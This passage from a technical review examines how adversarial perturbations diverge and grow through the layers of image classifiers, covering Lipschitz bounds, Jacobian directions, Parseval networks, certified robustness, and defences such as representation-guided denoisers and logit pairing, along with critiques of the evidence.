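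In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) mapped clean and attacked images at each layer using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. They counted a pair as overlapping if the attacked image was closer to its clean version than any clean image of another class was. A layer's score is the share of pairs that overlap, so 1 means that practically no image has moved far and 0 means that they all have.

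The experiments used two CIFAR-10 networks with standard training: the WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench and DENSER, a network with ten convolutions designed by evolutionary search. Auto-PGD ran for 100 steps, with perturbations limited to either 8/255 per pixel value or 0.5 in Euclidean length. It reduced the accuracy of both networks to nearly zero.

Valentim and colleagues conclude that differences emerge "early on", by which they mean before the final classification layers. In the first layers of both networks, the score stayed close to 1. The WideResNet has three groups of four blocks, and its score dropped most steeply in the third group. With the per-pixel budget, the score was almost zero from the first block of that group onwards, and with the Euclidean budget it was almost zero after the second. DENSER's score fell later in the network. With the Euclidean budget, it dropped below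 0.4 only at the last of ten convolutions, while the WideResNet's score stayed below 0.4 from the 23rd of 28 onwards.

For DENSER under the per-pixel budget, the score dropped sharply at an early convolution, returned to nearly 1 a few layers later, and then fell to zero. The early drop and recovery could be real, since a layer can shrink a difference that an earlier layer has enlarged. But t-SNE draws a new map for every layer, so the drop could also be an accident of one map. Valentim and colleagues used a single copy of each network and report that they could not reproduce the WideResNet results with retrained models, so the exact layers at which the score falls may be specific to those copies.

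The per-pixel budget allows a perturbation more than three times as long as the Euclidean budget does, so these results don't show that the per-pixel norm is inherently worse for hidden representations. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, found a similar mismatch between budgets that are common in the literature. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 0.03 and a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Against a normally trained ResNet-50, the successful per-pixel attacks had a Euclidean length between 1.3 and 1.7, at least five times the Euclidean budget. They also report that per-pixel attacks disperse the hidden representations most. If they used the same budgets for that comparison, the larger perturbation may be enough to explain the result.

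Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used linear CKA to compare the representations of clean images and their adversarial versions at each layer. They studied a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNette and ImageWoof, an easy and a hard subset of ImageNet. The attack was 20-step PGD, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets. They counted every convolution, activation, pooling and normalisation step as a layer, which gives around 80 layers for the WideResNet.

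In the networks with standard training, CKA fell to nearly zero by the final layer. Cianfarani and colleagues expected this because the attack targets the output, but they were surprised that so many early layers were almost unaffected. On the two ImageNet subsets, up to a third of all layers gave clean and adversarial images highly similar representations, and the pattern held for other architectures and budgets. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* reports the same decline towards the end of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR images. The decline appeared both with training on labels and with contrastive learning, which uses no labels and trains the network to give two altered versions of one photograph similar representations.

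Unlike the measures above, similarity to class averages shows which class an attacked image is approaching. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the representations of each CIFAR-10 class after every block of a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18, then measured the cosine similarity between test images and these class centres. Clean images became more similar to the centre of their own class from block to block. Images attacked with Auto-PGD at 8/255 did the same at first, but diverged from the clean images in the middle of the network and ended up close to the centre of a wrong class.

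The middle blocks still contain some information about the correct class. When Sun and colleagues assigned each attacked image to the nearest class centre at the second, third or fourth block of the ResNet-20, they got more than 35% right at each block, compared with 4.91% for the network's own output. They built a defence that tries to detect attacked images and then classifies them by a vote of these three blocks. It reached 44.17% accuracy on attacked images with the ResNet-20 and 46.1% with the ResNet-18, which they take as evidence that ordinary networks are inherently robust.

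That conclusion does not follow, because the attack was designed to change the final output, not to disturb the middle blocks any more than this required. Sun and colleagues describe no adaptive attack on the voting scheme, and they chose the three blocks by their accuracy on attacked images. The experiment is good evidence of where a standard attack overturns the correct class, but it provides little evidence of how strong the defence is.

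Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 ten times, each time aiming at a different class, and listed the channels that changed most in each layer. The ten lists were similar in the early layers but varied a lot in the late ones. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, again with ten target classes. They suggest that early layers respond to edges and textures, which all classes share, while late layers respond to features of particular classes. Together with the class-centre measurements, these results suggest that the small early divergence is much the same whichever class the attacker targets, and that the movement towards a particular wrong class develops later.

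### Adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues also trained a second VGG-16 on an equal mix of clean images and PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. They then compared the sensitivity ratios of the two networks, that is, the change in a channel's activations divided by their clean size. The table gives the ratios after the last four convolutions, along with the accuracy of each network under the same kind of attack. (It leaves out the ReLU steps, where tiny denominators probably distort the ratio.)

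| Training | Budget | Conv. 10 | Conv. 11 | Conv. 12 | Conv. 13 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 20.6% |
| Standard | 4/255 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 2.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 72.2% |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 57.5% |
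| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 37.2% |

At a budget of 8/255, adversarial training reduced the ratio after the last convolution from 1.88 to 0.66. The standard network had a higher ratio than that, 1.08, even at a budget of 1/255. The absolute changes were also smaller in the adversarially trained network, and Zhang and colleagues found the same reduction in an Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Because the ratio divides by the clean activations, an overall shrinking of the activations can't by itself explain its decline.

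Across the six rows, accuracy falls steadily as the ratio after the last convolution rises, even between rows from different networks. We would expect this if divergence caused the errors, but a larger budget raises the ratio and lowers the accuracy of almost any network. The useful evidence therefore comes from comparing just two networks, which differ in their training.

The ratio also grows differently with the budget in the two networks. In the adversarially trained network, it grows roughly in proportion. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 multiplied the ratio after the last convolution by six, from 0.11 to 0.66. In the standard network, the same increase less than doubled it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the standard network's intermediate layers remove some of the noise. A simpler explanation is that the ratio was nearing its maximum, since a larger budget can't replace much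 more of a representation once an attack has replaced most of it. If a channel's clean and adversarial activations have the same total size, the difference between them can be at most twice that size, so the ratio cannot exceed 2. The standard network had reached 1.88.

Cianfarani and colleagues found that CKA between clean and adversarial images in their adversarially trained networks stayed high through most of the network and declined only in about the last ten layers. This held for several kinds of attack, including perturbations of a compressed version of the image, but not for an attack that draws artificial snowflakes over the picture. They describe the clean and adversarial representations of robust networks as indistinguishable by similarity measures.

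Adversarially trained networks still make many mistakes. The adversarially trained WideResNet classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones. The attack therefore overturned about half of its correct answers, even though the clean and adversarial representations looked nearly the same through most of the layers. Some of the changes that cause these errors may occur in the last ten layers. Others may occur earlier without being detected by CKA, which can miss changes that are small or common to all images.

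*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* reports that the similarity between the two sets, measured by CKA, rose further with a larger training budget, especially in the later layers. This held for both contrastive networks and networks that learn from labels. The main text concludes that increasing the similarity "improves robustness", particularly near the end of the network.

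In one network, the CKA similarity between representations of clean and adversarial images was high except in some intermediate layers. The network's encoder, the part that produces the representations, was adversarially trained with a contrastive loss and no labels, then kept fixed while a linear classifier learned to predict the classes. Under a 40-step PGD attack on the classifier's loss at 8/255, the network's accuracy was 11.91%, compared with 32.52% for a network trained with labels throughout. Its accuracy was 65.88% under attacks on the contrastive loss at the same budget, so its training had mainly prepared it for attacks on that loss.

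When the experimenters then trained the whole network on labelled adversarial images, the dip became smaller and robustness improved. They suggest the dip may explain the earlier weakness. But the extra training also taught the encoder about the classes and exposed it to attacks on the loss used in the test. Either could have improved robustness, and the smaller dip could be a by-product.

The experiments with larger training budgets have the same limitation. In each case the experimenters changed the training, which changed both similarity and robustness. They never set the similarity directly while keeping the rest of the training the same, so they could not tell whether it caused the change in robustness.

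Greater similarity between clean and adversarial representations does not always go with greater robustness. When Cianfarani and colleagues made their adversarially trained networks larger, the two representations became less similar, yet the wider networks were slightly more robust. Against attacks made for the network itself, accuracy was 38% for a WideResNet of the basic width, 41% at five times that width and 43% at ten times. They suggest that a larger network has enough capacity to separate the two kinds of image.

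### Random noise

If an adversarial perturbation causes no more divergence from the clean image than random noise does, the divergence can't be what makes it harmful. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues calculated the sensitivity ratio at each convolution of their two VGG-16 networks for a public set of CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise at five levels of severity.

In the standard network, the ratio climbed from layer to layer under PGD. Under noise, it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose again through the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues think the early layers are especially sensitive to noise because it consists largely of rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Tiny denominators probably didn't cause the peak, because the clean activations are the same in both comparisons and PGD produced no such peak. The peak might still depend on which channels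 they included, since their curves cover only the most sensitive channels of each layer.

The accuracies differ even more:

| Training | Clean | Mildest noise | Strongest noise | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 82.7% | 39.9% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 72.2% | 37.2% |

Zhang and colleagues did not match the sizes of the perturbations, but the attack did far more damage with a smaller one. The mildest noise in this set has a standard deviation of about 4% of the brightness range, which gives it a Euclidean length of about 2.2. The length of a PGD perturbation at 2/255 can't exceed 0.43, about one-fifth of that. The size of the change to the image therefore cannot explain the errors, so its direction must matter.

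It is harder to say whether the size of the hidden divergence can explain the errors. The ratio rises with depth for noise too, so a fair test would compare noise and attacks that produce the same ratio in a late layer. If the network still made many more errors under attack, the direction of the movement would matter in that layer too.

The adversarially trained network lost less than six percentage points even under the strongest noise, although it had trained only on clean and PGD images. Its ratios were also lower under noise. The effect of adversarial training on the layers therefore extends beyond the perturbations that PGD finds.

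### Where the measures disagree

According to Cianfarani and colleagues, a good part of the network is largely unaffected by the attack. In the measurements of Steinberg and Munro, the distance mostly grows from one checkpoint to the next. Both can be right, because CKA hardly reacts to small changes. With a single feature, linear CKA is the square of the correlation between the clean and adversarial values. Suppose that an attack adds to each clean value a change that is unrelated to it, and that these changes vary $r$ times as much as the clean values do. Then

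$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}.$$

CKA is 0.99 when $r = 0.1$, 0.92 when $r = 0.3$, and 0.5 when $r = 1$, where the changes vary as much as the clean values. If $r$ started at 0.03 and doubled at every layer, CKA would stay above 0.94 for the first four layers and drop to about 0.5 by the sixth. CKA can therefore stay nearly flat and then drop sharply even when the perturbation grows at a constant rate.

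The t-SNE score has a similar limitation. A pair continues to overlap until the attacked image has moved further than the distance to the nearest clean image of another class, so the score can stay at 1 while the distance between the pair's two representations multiplies. Both measures are poor guides to where the divergence begins, but they are more useful for finding where it becomes large compared with the ordinary differences between images.

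The measures also disagree at the logits, where the normalised distance dips but CKA is close to its minimum. The attacks differed in strength, with a budget of 3/255 in one case and 8/255 in the other, but the measures also respond to different things. CKA can stay at 1 even when every prediction flips, as long as the images keep their arrangement, and it falls to nearly zero only if the attack breaks up the groups that the clean images form. The maps of Valentim and colleagues show this breakup in the last layer, where clean images cluster by class but the clusters of attacked images mix true classes. The low CKA at the output therefore reflects how widely the images of each class scatter, as well as how far they move.

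A third disagreement, about the last layers of adversarially trained networks, is harder to resolve. Cianfarani and colleagues found that the two sets of representations separate in roughly the last ten layers. In Zhang and colleagues' network, however, the sensitivity ratio falls between the twelfth and thirteenth convolutions at all eight budgets they tried. The ratio would fall even if the perturbation had grown, as long as the clean activations had grown proportionally more. But the networks also had different architectures, and one was trained on a mix of clean and attacked images. The choice of measure may also play a part, as it did for Klabunde and colleagues. Applying both measures to the same network would test this.

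## Why does a small change to the input grow inside the network?

A layer's amplification factor is the size of a perturbation after the layer divided by its size before. The layer's weights set an upper limit on this factor, and multiplying the limits of successive layers gives an upper limit on the divergence at any depth. The actual divergence is usually far below this limit. How much a perturbation grows depends mainly on its direction, and attacks find directions that the network amplifies much more than it does random noise.

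### The upper limit

Szegedy and colleagues derived this limit in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that first reported adversarial examples. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W_l$, adds a constant vector and applies a ReLU. The constant is the same for the clean and the attacked image, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The ReLU can't increase the distance between them. The only thing that can is the matrix, and the most it can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, written $\|W_l\|$. Therefore

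$$\|z_l(x') - z_l(x)\| \le \|W_l\|\,\|z_{l-1}(x') - z_{l-1}(x)\|.$$

The same holds for the layer before, and so on back to the image, which gives

$$\|z_l(x') - z_l(x)\| \le \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{l} L_i\Big)\,\|\delta\|, \qquad L_i = \|W_i\|.$$

$L_i$ is an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest amplification factor that any pair of inputs can produce. Across ten layers with $L_i = 1.5$, a perturbation can grow by a factor of up to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Networks with shortcuts have a similar limit. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a layer adds several inputs together, their constants also add. A block that adds its own input to its output can therefore reach 1.5 even if the layers inside it have a constant of only 0.5.

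A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still gives this product as the basic bound, but the bound is usually far too high to be informative. Szegedy and colleagues calculated constants between 2.75 and 11 for the layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with eight layers of weights. Leaving aside the normalisation steps, their product is about 790,000, so the bound would allow a perturbation of length 0.001 to move the logits by up to 790. Newer networks can also have large bounds, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists values from about 52,500 to 195,600 for three versions of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one guarantees that there are none nearby.

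The product is too high partly because it combines the largest growth at each layer, even when the layers stretch different directions most. Suppose that layer 1 triples the first feature and halves the second, and that layer 2 halves the first and triples the second. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the bound is 9. But the two layers together multiply both features by 1.5, so no perturbation can grow by more than that. In experiments reported in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product was significantly higher than the actual constant. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), which makes it impractical for large networks. Even the exact constant would describe the worst case over all pairs of inputs, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

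Growth alone does not cause errors. If each of ten layers multiplied everything by 1.5, the perturbation would grow by a factor of about 58, but so would the margin and the distances between clean photographs, and no prediction would change. To explain the errors, we need a reason why an adversarial perturbation grows more than ordinary differences between images do.

### Why direction matters

For a small enough perturbation, the network behaves almost like a linear function:

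$$z_l(x + \delta) - z_l(x) \approx J_l(x)\,\delta.$$

The matrix $J_l(x)$ is the Jacobian, which lists how fast each feature at layer $l$ changes with each pixel value. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and a factor $\sigma_k$ for each. The Jacobian stretches or shrinks a perturbation along $v_k$ by $\sigma_k$ and turns it into an output direction $u_k$. The output directions are perpendicular to one another too, so if $\alpha_k$ is the part of $\delta$ that lies along $v_k$, then

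$$\|J_l\,\delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,\alpha_k^2}.$$

Suppose that the input has 100 dimensions, and that one singular value is 3 and the other 99 are 0.9. A random perturbation of length 1 has, on average, a hundredth of its squared length in each direction. Its typical length afterwards is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 99 \times 0.9^2}{100}} \approx 0.94,$$

so it shrinks slightly. A perturbation of the same length that points along $v_1$ triples. Now put ten such layers in a row, with stretched directions that have nothing to do with one another. The random perturbation shrinks to about 0.56 of its original length, although the product bound would allow it to grow 59,000 times.

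Gradient-based attacks automatically favour the directions that the network stretches. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits and $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole network, the gradient with respect to the image is $J^{\top} g$. Its component along $v_k$ is $\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot g)$, which is larger where the network stretches more. In the 100-dimensional example, if $g$ is spread evenly over the output directions, a step along this gradient grows by a factor of 1.28. This is well below the factor of 3 along $v_1$, but a random step would shrink. The larger the gap between the top singular value and the rest, the more closely the gradient step aligns with $v_1$.

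Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether this linear approximation predicts actual errors. For an attack along the gradient, they estimated how long the perturbation must be before class $j$ overtakes the predicted class:

$$\hat\varepsilon_j = \frac{\text{predicted class's logit} - \text{class } j\text{'s logit}}{\text{rate at which class } j \text{ catches up}}.$$

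If the logit for "horse" exceeds the logit for "deer" by 1.5, and the gap shrinks by 3 for each unit of perturbation length, a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to close it. Cubuk and colleagues compared the smallest such estimate with the true threshold for every test image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two agreed well for images that needed only a small perturbation, and less well for the others.

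The formula also implies that a small perturbation can easily flip the classification of an image with a tiny lead, even if the perturbation hardly grows. Cubuk and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability mainly to such small leads, which they also found in linear models without hidden layers.

### Noise and attacks of the same size

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) compared FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 test images with random noise scaled to the same size, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not match the two sizes. The study measured how far the representations had moved after each residual unit (a few layers with a shortcut around them) of a ResNet-110, and plotted the results for ten images. The network has three stages of 18 units each.

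In the first two stages, random and adversarial perturbations both mostly grew, but the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end.

An adversarial perturbation can jump in size in the last units only if it lies along the few directions that they still stretch, because these units have fewer singular values above 1 than earlier units do. They also have more singular values of zero, so they erase more directions completely, which probably explains why the noise shrinks. Rothauge and colleagues checked the alignment by splitting the perturbation into its components along the singular vectors of four units in the third stage. The perturbation was much more closely aligned with the leading singular vector in the last unit than in the earlier ones. The random perturbations showed no such alignment.

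The singular values barely changed from one image to another. In a typical unit, many values were almost exactly 1, because the shortcut passes its input on unchanged, and fewer were above 1. So the potential for growth was about the same for every image examined, and noise and attack differed in their direction.

This is the most direct evidence for the direction-based account, but it comes from two closely related networks and one attack. Rothauge and colleagues say they don't know how much the result depends on the attack method or why the alignment arises. The gradient argument above partly explains the alignment, since FGSM uses the signs of a gradient that already leans towards the directions the whole network amplifies. Rothauge and colleagues also corrected the distances only for the number of activations in each stage, so the plots don't show how much the differences between clean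 images grew over the same units.

### A few large jumps

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, looked for similar jumps in a wider range of networks. They trained detectors for adversarial images on the hypothesis that most of the growth happens at one or a few steps between layers. To test the hypothesis, they compared clean and perturbed images in twelve combinations of dataset and network. Their version of the amplification factor uses squared distances, each divided by the number of features in the layer:

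$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + 0.0001}.$$

A value of 4 therefore means that the distance per feature has doubled. The small constant prevents division by zero.

The benign limit for each step was the average $A_k$ under harmless changes (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise) plus three standard deviations. Of the harmlessly changed images, 3.57% exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 87.51% of images attacked with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or AutoAttack. On average, the largest $A_k$ made up 70.17% of the sum over all steps.

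| Dataset | Networks | Attacked images above the limit | Share of the largest $A_k$ | Where the largest $A_k$ usually falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 97.5%, 89.8% | 89.9%, 75.8% | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 95.8%, 96.8% | 67.0%, 62.7% | Last hidden layer to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83.5%, 84.1% | 59.8%, 50.8% | Third to fourth residual stage |
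| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82.3%, 83.9% | 79.6%, 77.6% | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 84.6%, 86.2% | 75.7%, 71.4% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84.1%, 81.6% | 53.2%, 78.4% | Image to first block |

The difference between 3.57% and 87.51% is large, but harmless changes are a weak basis for comparison. Flipping a photograph changes its pixel values far more than an attack is allowed to, and a good classifier then brings the two versions closer together because they show the same object. The amplification is therefore low partly because the initial change is so large. Noise is a fairer comparison. Yun and colleagues also tested a detector that combines the largest $A_k$ with a measure of how stable the output is. When they set its threshold using noise alone, with false alarms on about 5% of noisy images, it still flagged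 79.83% of attacks. This suggests that the network probably does amplify attacks more than noise, though the stability measure may account for some of the detections.

The concentration figures are harder to interpret because squaring makes a single jump look more dominant. If seven steps leave the distance per feature unchanged and one triples it, the tripling step's share is 9/16, or 56%. Without squaring, its share would be 3/10, or 30%.

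Dividing by the number of features can also create a jump where the perturbation hasn't grown. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If the perturbation has the same total length in the last hidden layer and the logits, $A_k$ is about 51. It would be about 5 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and about 0.5 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This matches the table, where the largest jump falls at the logits in all four CIFAR-10 networks and in none of the others. Steinberg and Munro divided by the typical distance between clean images instead, and found that the divergence in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell between the last hidden layer and the logits. I suspect that the jump at the logits is mostly due to scale.

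The jump in the first block of the ImageNet VGGs needs a different explanation, since that block has more features than the image has pixel values. The first layer could still be enlarging every difference between images, adversarial or not. Yun and colleagues set a separate benign limit for each step, which partly corrects for such effects, but the share of the largest $A_k$ has no such correction.

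A large jump doesn't seem to be necessary for an attack to succeed either. PGD exceeded the benign limit on 99.94% of images, but Carlini-Wagner exceeded it on only about 76% and AutoAttack on about 80%, even though these two attacks rarely fail against networks with standard training. Yun and colleagues describe the hypothesis as dependent on the setting.

### Do ReLU layers amplify the perturbation?

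A ReLU never moves two activations further apart. It preserves their difference if both are positive and shrinks it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their sensitivity ratios that ReLU layers amplify the error and convolutions reduce it, but the ratio probably jumps at the ReLUs because they set many clean activations to zero, which shrinks the denominator.

The same effect explains why the ratio falls again at the convolutions. A convolution mixes many channels, so its output for a clean image is rarely close to zero everywhere. The denominator therefore grows again, and the ratio drops even if the convolution removes none of the perturbation. A better comparison is from one convolution to the next. In the network with standard training, at a budget of 2/255, the ratio rises by 20% to 36% each time over the last four convolutions, much less than at the ReLUs. Any growth in absolute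 distance over these steps must come from the convolutions, or from a normalisation step that multiplies the activations by a number greater than 1.

ReLUs can, however, affect growth indirectly by changing a perturbation's direction. Suppose an attack changes two features from (1, −0.5) to (2, −1.5), and the next layer adds them together. Without a ReLU, the sum is 0.5 both times, so the next layer cancels the perturbation. With a ReLU, the features become (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the sum rises from 1 to 2. The ReLU shortens the perturbation from 1.41 to 1, but also removes the part that would have cancelled the rest. We can't tell how often this happens from Zhang and colleagues' ratios, because they don't record direction.

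### Limiting the growth by design

Instead of measuring amplification, some researchers build networks that rule it out. Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which keep all the singular values of each hidden layer's weights close to 1. After every training step, they apply the correction

$$W \leftarrow (1 + \beta)\,W - \beta\,W W^{\top} W,$$

where $\beta$ is a small number (0.0003 for CIFAR-10). It changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma + \beta(\sigma - \sigma^3)$, so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. They also replace the sum at each shortcut with a weighted average, so that constants no longer add up.

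The constraint did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 went from 95.63% to 96.28%. It improved robustness modestly. Accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.76% under FGSM perturbations about 1% as long as the image, and from 67.21% to 69.10% at about 2.2%. Adversarial training without the constraint reached 84.87% at the larger size. Cisse and colleagues used no attack stronger than FGSM, so these results are weak evidence of how the networks would do under PGD or AutoAttack.

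Adversarial training also seems to work differently from the Parseval constraint, which spreads the images over more directions. It made the network more robust without doing this. In the last hidden layer of a smaller network, 99% of the variation between images took up 0.5% of the available dimensions after standard training and 0.4% after adversarial training, compared with 56% in the Parseval network.

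A limit on growth protects a prediction only if the margin is large enough. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$. An image with margin $m$ is therefore safe from every perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For a margin of $m = 1.5$, this distance is 1.06 if $L = 1$, but only 0.018 if $L = 58$. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten. Parseval networks constrain the hidden layers but control the last layer only loosely, through an ordinary penalty on large weights, so the hidden-layer constraint alone doesn't give a useful guarantee.

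Later designs control the whole network. According to *LiST*, they have traditionally fixed $L$ at 1, either by dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value or by making all the singular values equal to 1. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and are safe by the formula. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below this share, so it can't be too optimistic, unlike a result under AutoAttack.

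Limiting the Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy on clean images. In principle, a network with a constant of 1 could still separate the classes, because two random CIFAR-10 photographs are about 20 apart and the perturbation budgets are much smaller. The drop in accuracy probably comes from training. When the logits can't grow freely, even a correctly classified image may have a substantial loss, and training can reduce the total loss by widening many margins that are already large instead of correcting a few hard errors. Multiplying the logits by a larger number before calculating the loss puts more weight on the errors, but results in smaller margins. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a setting of this kind, called the temperature, to control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

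The loss of accuracy has been most serious on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls poor performance on datasets like ImageNet the main criticism of the approach, and tries to overcome it with networks of a billion parameters or more. Its certified robust accuracy on ImageNet is 8% higher than that of earlier work at a Euclidean budget of 1, and 3% higher at 36/255, but the two budgets needed separately trained models with different settings. Both budgets are small compared with those of ordinary attacks. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.

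## Does training a network to keep the two representations close make it robust?

Penalising representation divergence during training can make a network more robust, but it adds little to adversarial training. The two boldest early claims were for a denoising network and adversarial logit pairing, but both methods scored below 1% accuracy on ImageNet when other researchers re-tested them. Later penalties, added to adversarial training, raised robust accuracy by about two percentage points in their inventors' own tests. In the most thorough independent test, which covered logit pairing, the gain disappeared when the baseline was trained only on attacked images.

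### The loss and its loopholes

These methods add a divergence penalty to the training loss. In its general form, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{l \in S} d\big(z_l(x),\, z_l(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ is the adversarial version of $x$. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ rewards correct labels, and may use the clean image, the attacked one or both. $S$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies, $d$ is a distance such as L1, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the classification loss.

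A network can reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same representation, but then it can't distinguish between classes. The classification loss rules out this collapse only if $\lambda$ is small enough. With ten classes, a collapsed network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a classification loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and a penalty of zero. Suppose a useful network has a classification loss of 1.20 and a total divergence of $D$. Its overall loss is lower than the collapsed network's only if $\lambda D$ is below 1.10.

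Shrinking the representations is even easier. As the earlier halving example showed, a layer's output can shrink without changing any prediction if the next layer's weights grow to compensate. An L1 penalty then falls while the classification loss stays the same, so the classification loss doesn't prevent the shrinking. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread and makes shrinking easier still. If a layer's output shrinks, the next normalisation step restores the scale, so the later weights don't need to grow.

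Gradient masking, which can arise unintentionally during training, can also lower the penalty. If the attack used in training finds only a nearly harmless $x'$, the representation of $x'$ will stay close to that of $x$.

### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to clean up ImageNet photographs before they reached the classifier, an Inception-v3. They left the classifier itself unchanged, which rules out shrinking and collapse.

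Liao and colleagues' first denoiser learned to restore the original pixels. At an attack budget of 16/255, it cut the average pixel difference from the clean image by 62%, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. They followed 30 of the denoised images through the classifier. The remaining difference grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was close to the difference the original attack caused.

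They therefore trained the denoiser to minimise the difference inside the classifier instead:

$$\|z_l(\hat x) - z_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $\hat x$ is the denoised image and $l$ is either the last convolutional layer or the logits. Because the classifier is fixed, $z_l(x)$ is a fixed target. With the logit version, the difference at the final layer fell nearly to the level that random noise causes. The pixels, however, ended up further from the clean image than they had been before denoising.

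Accuracy on attacked images was 75.2% at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 76.2% on clean images. A version guided by the last convolutional layer won a 2017 defence competition among 107 teams. A denoiser trained on class labels instead scored higher in the same two tests, at 75.8% and 73.2%, so matching the representations was not essential to these results.

None of the attacks in those tests took the denoiser into account. Liao and colleagues call them white-box attacks, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network. Accuracy fell to 0% with perturbations of 4/255, and every attempt to produce a particular wrong class succeeded.

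The denoiser had learned to bring the representations together for 210,000 attacked images prepared in advance, but it did not do so for attacks made against the denoiser itself. Adversarial training avoids this particular weakness by making new attacks against the current network throughout training, and most of the penalties below do the same.

### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) applies the penalty to the logits and trains the classifier itself. Adversarial training gives the clean and attacked photographs of a horse the same label, but it doesn't indicate that they are more alike than photographs of two different horses. Logit pairing adds this information by penalizing the squared distance between their logits with the term $\lambda\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2$.

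On ImageNet at 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The gains on smaller datasets were modest, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each ImageNet attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is easier to defend against than an attack that may produce any error, particularly with 1,000 classes, many of them similar dog breeds.

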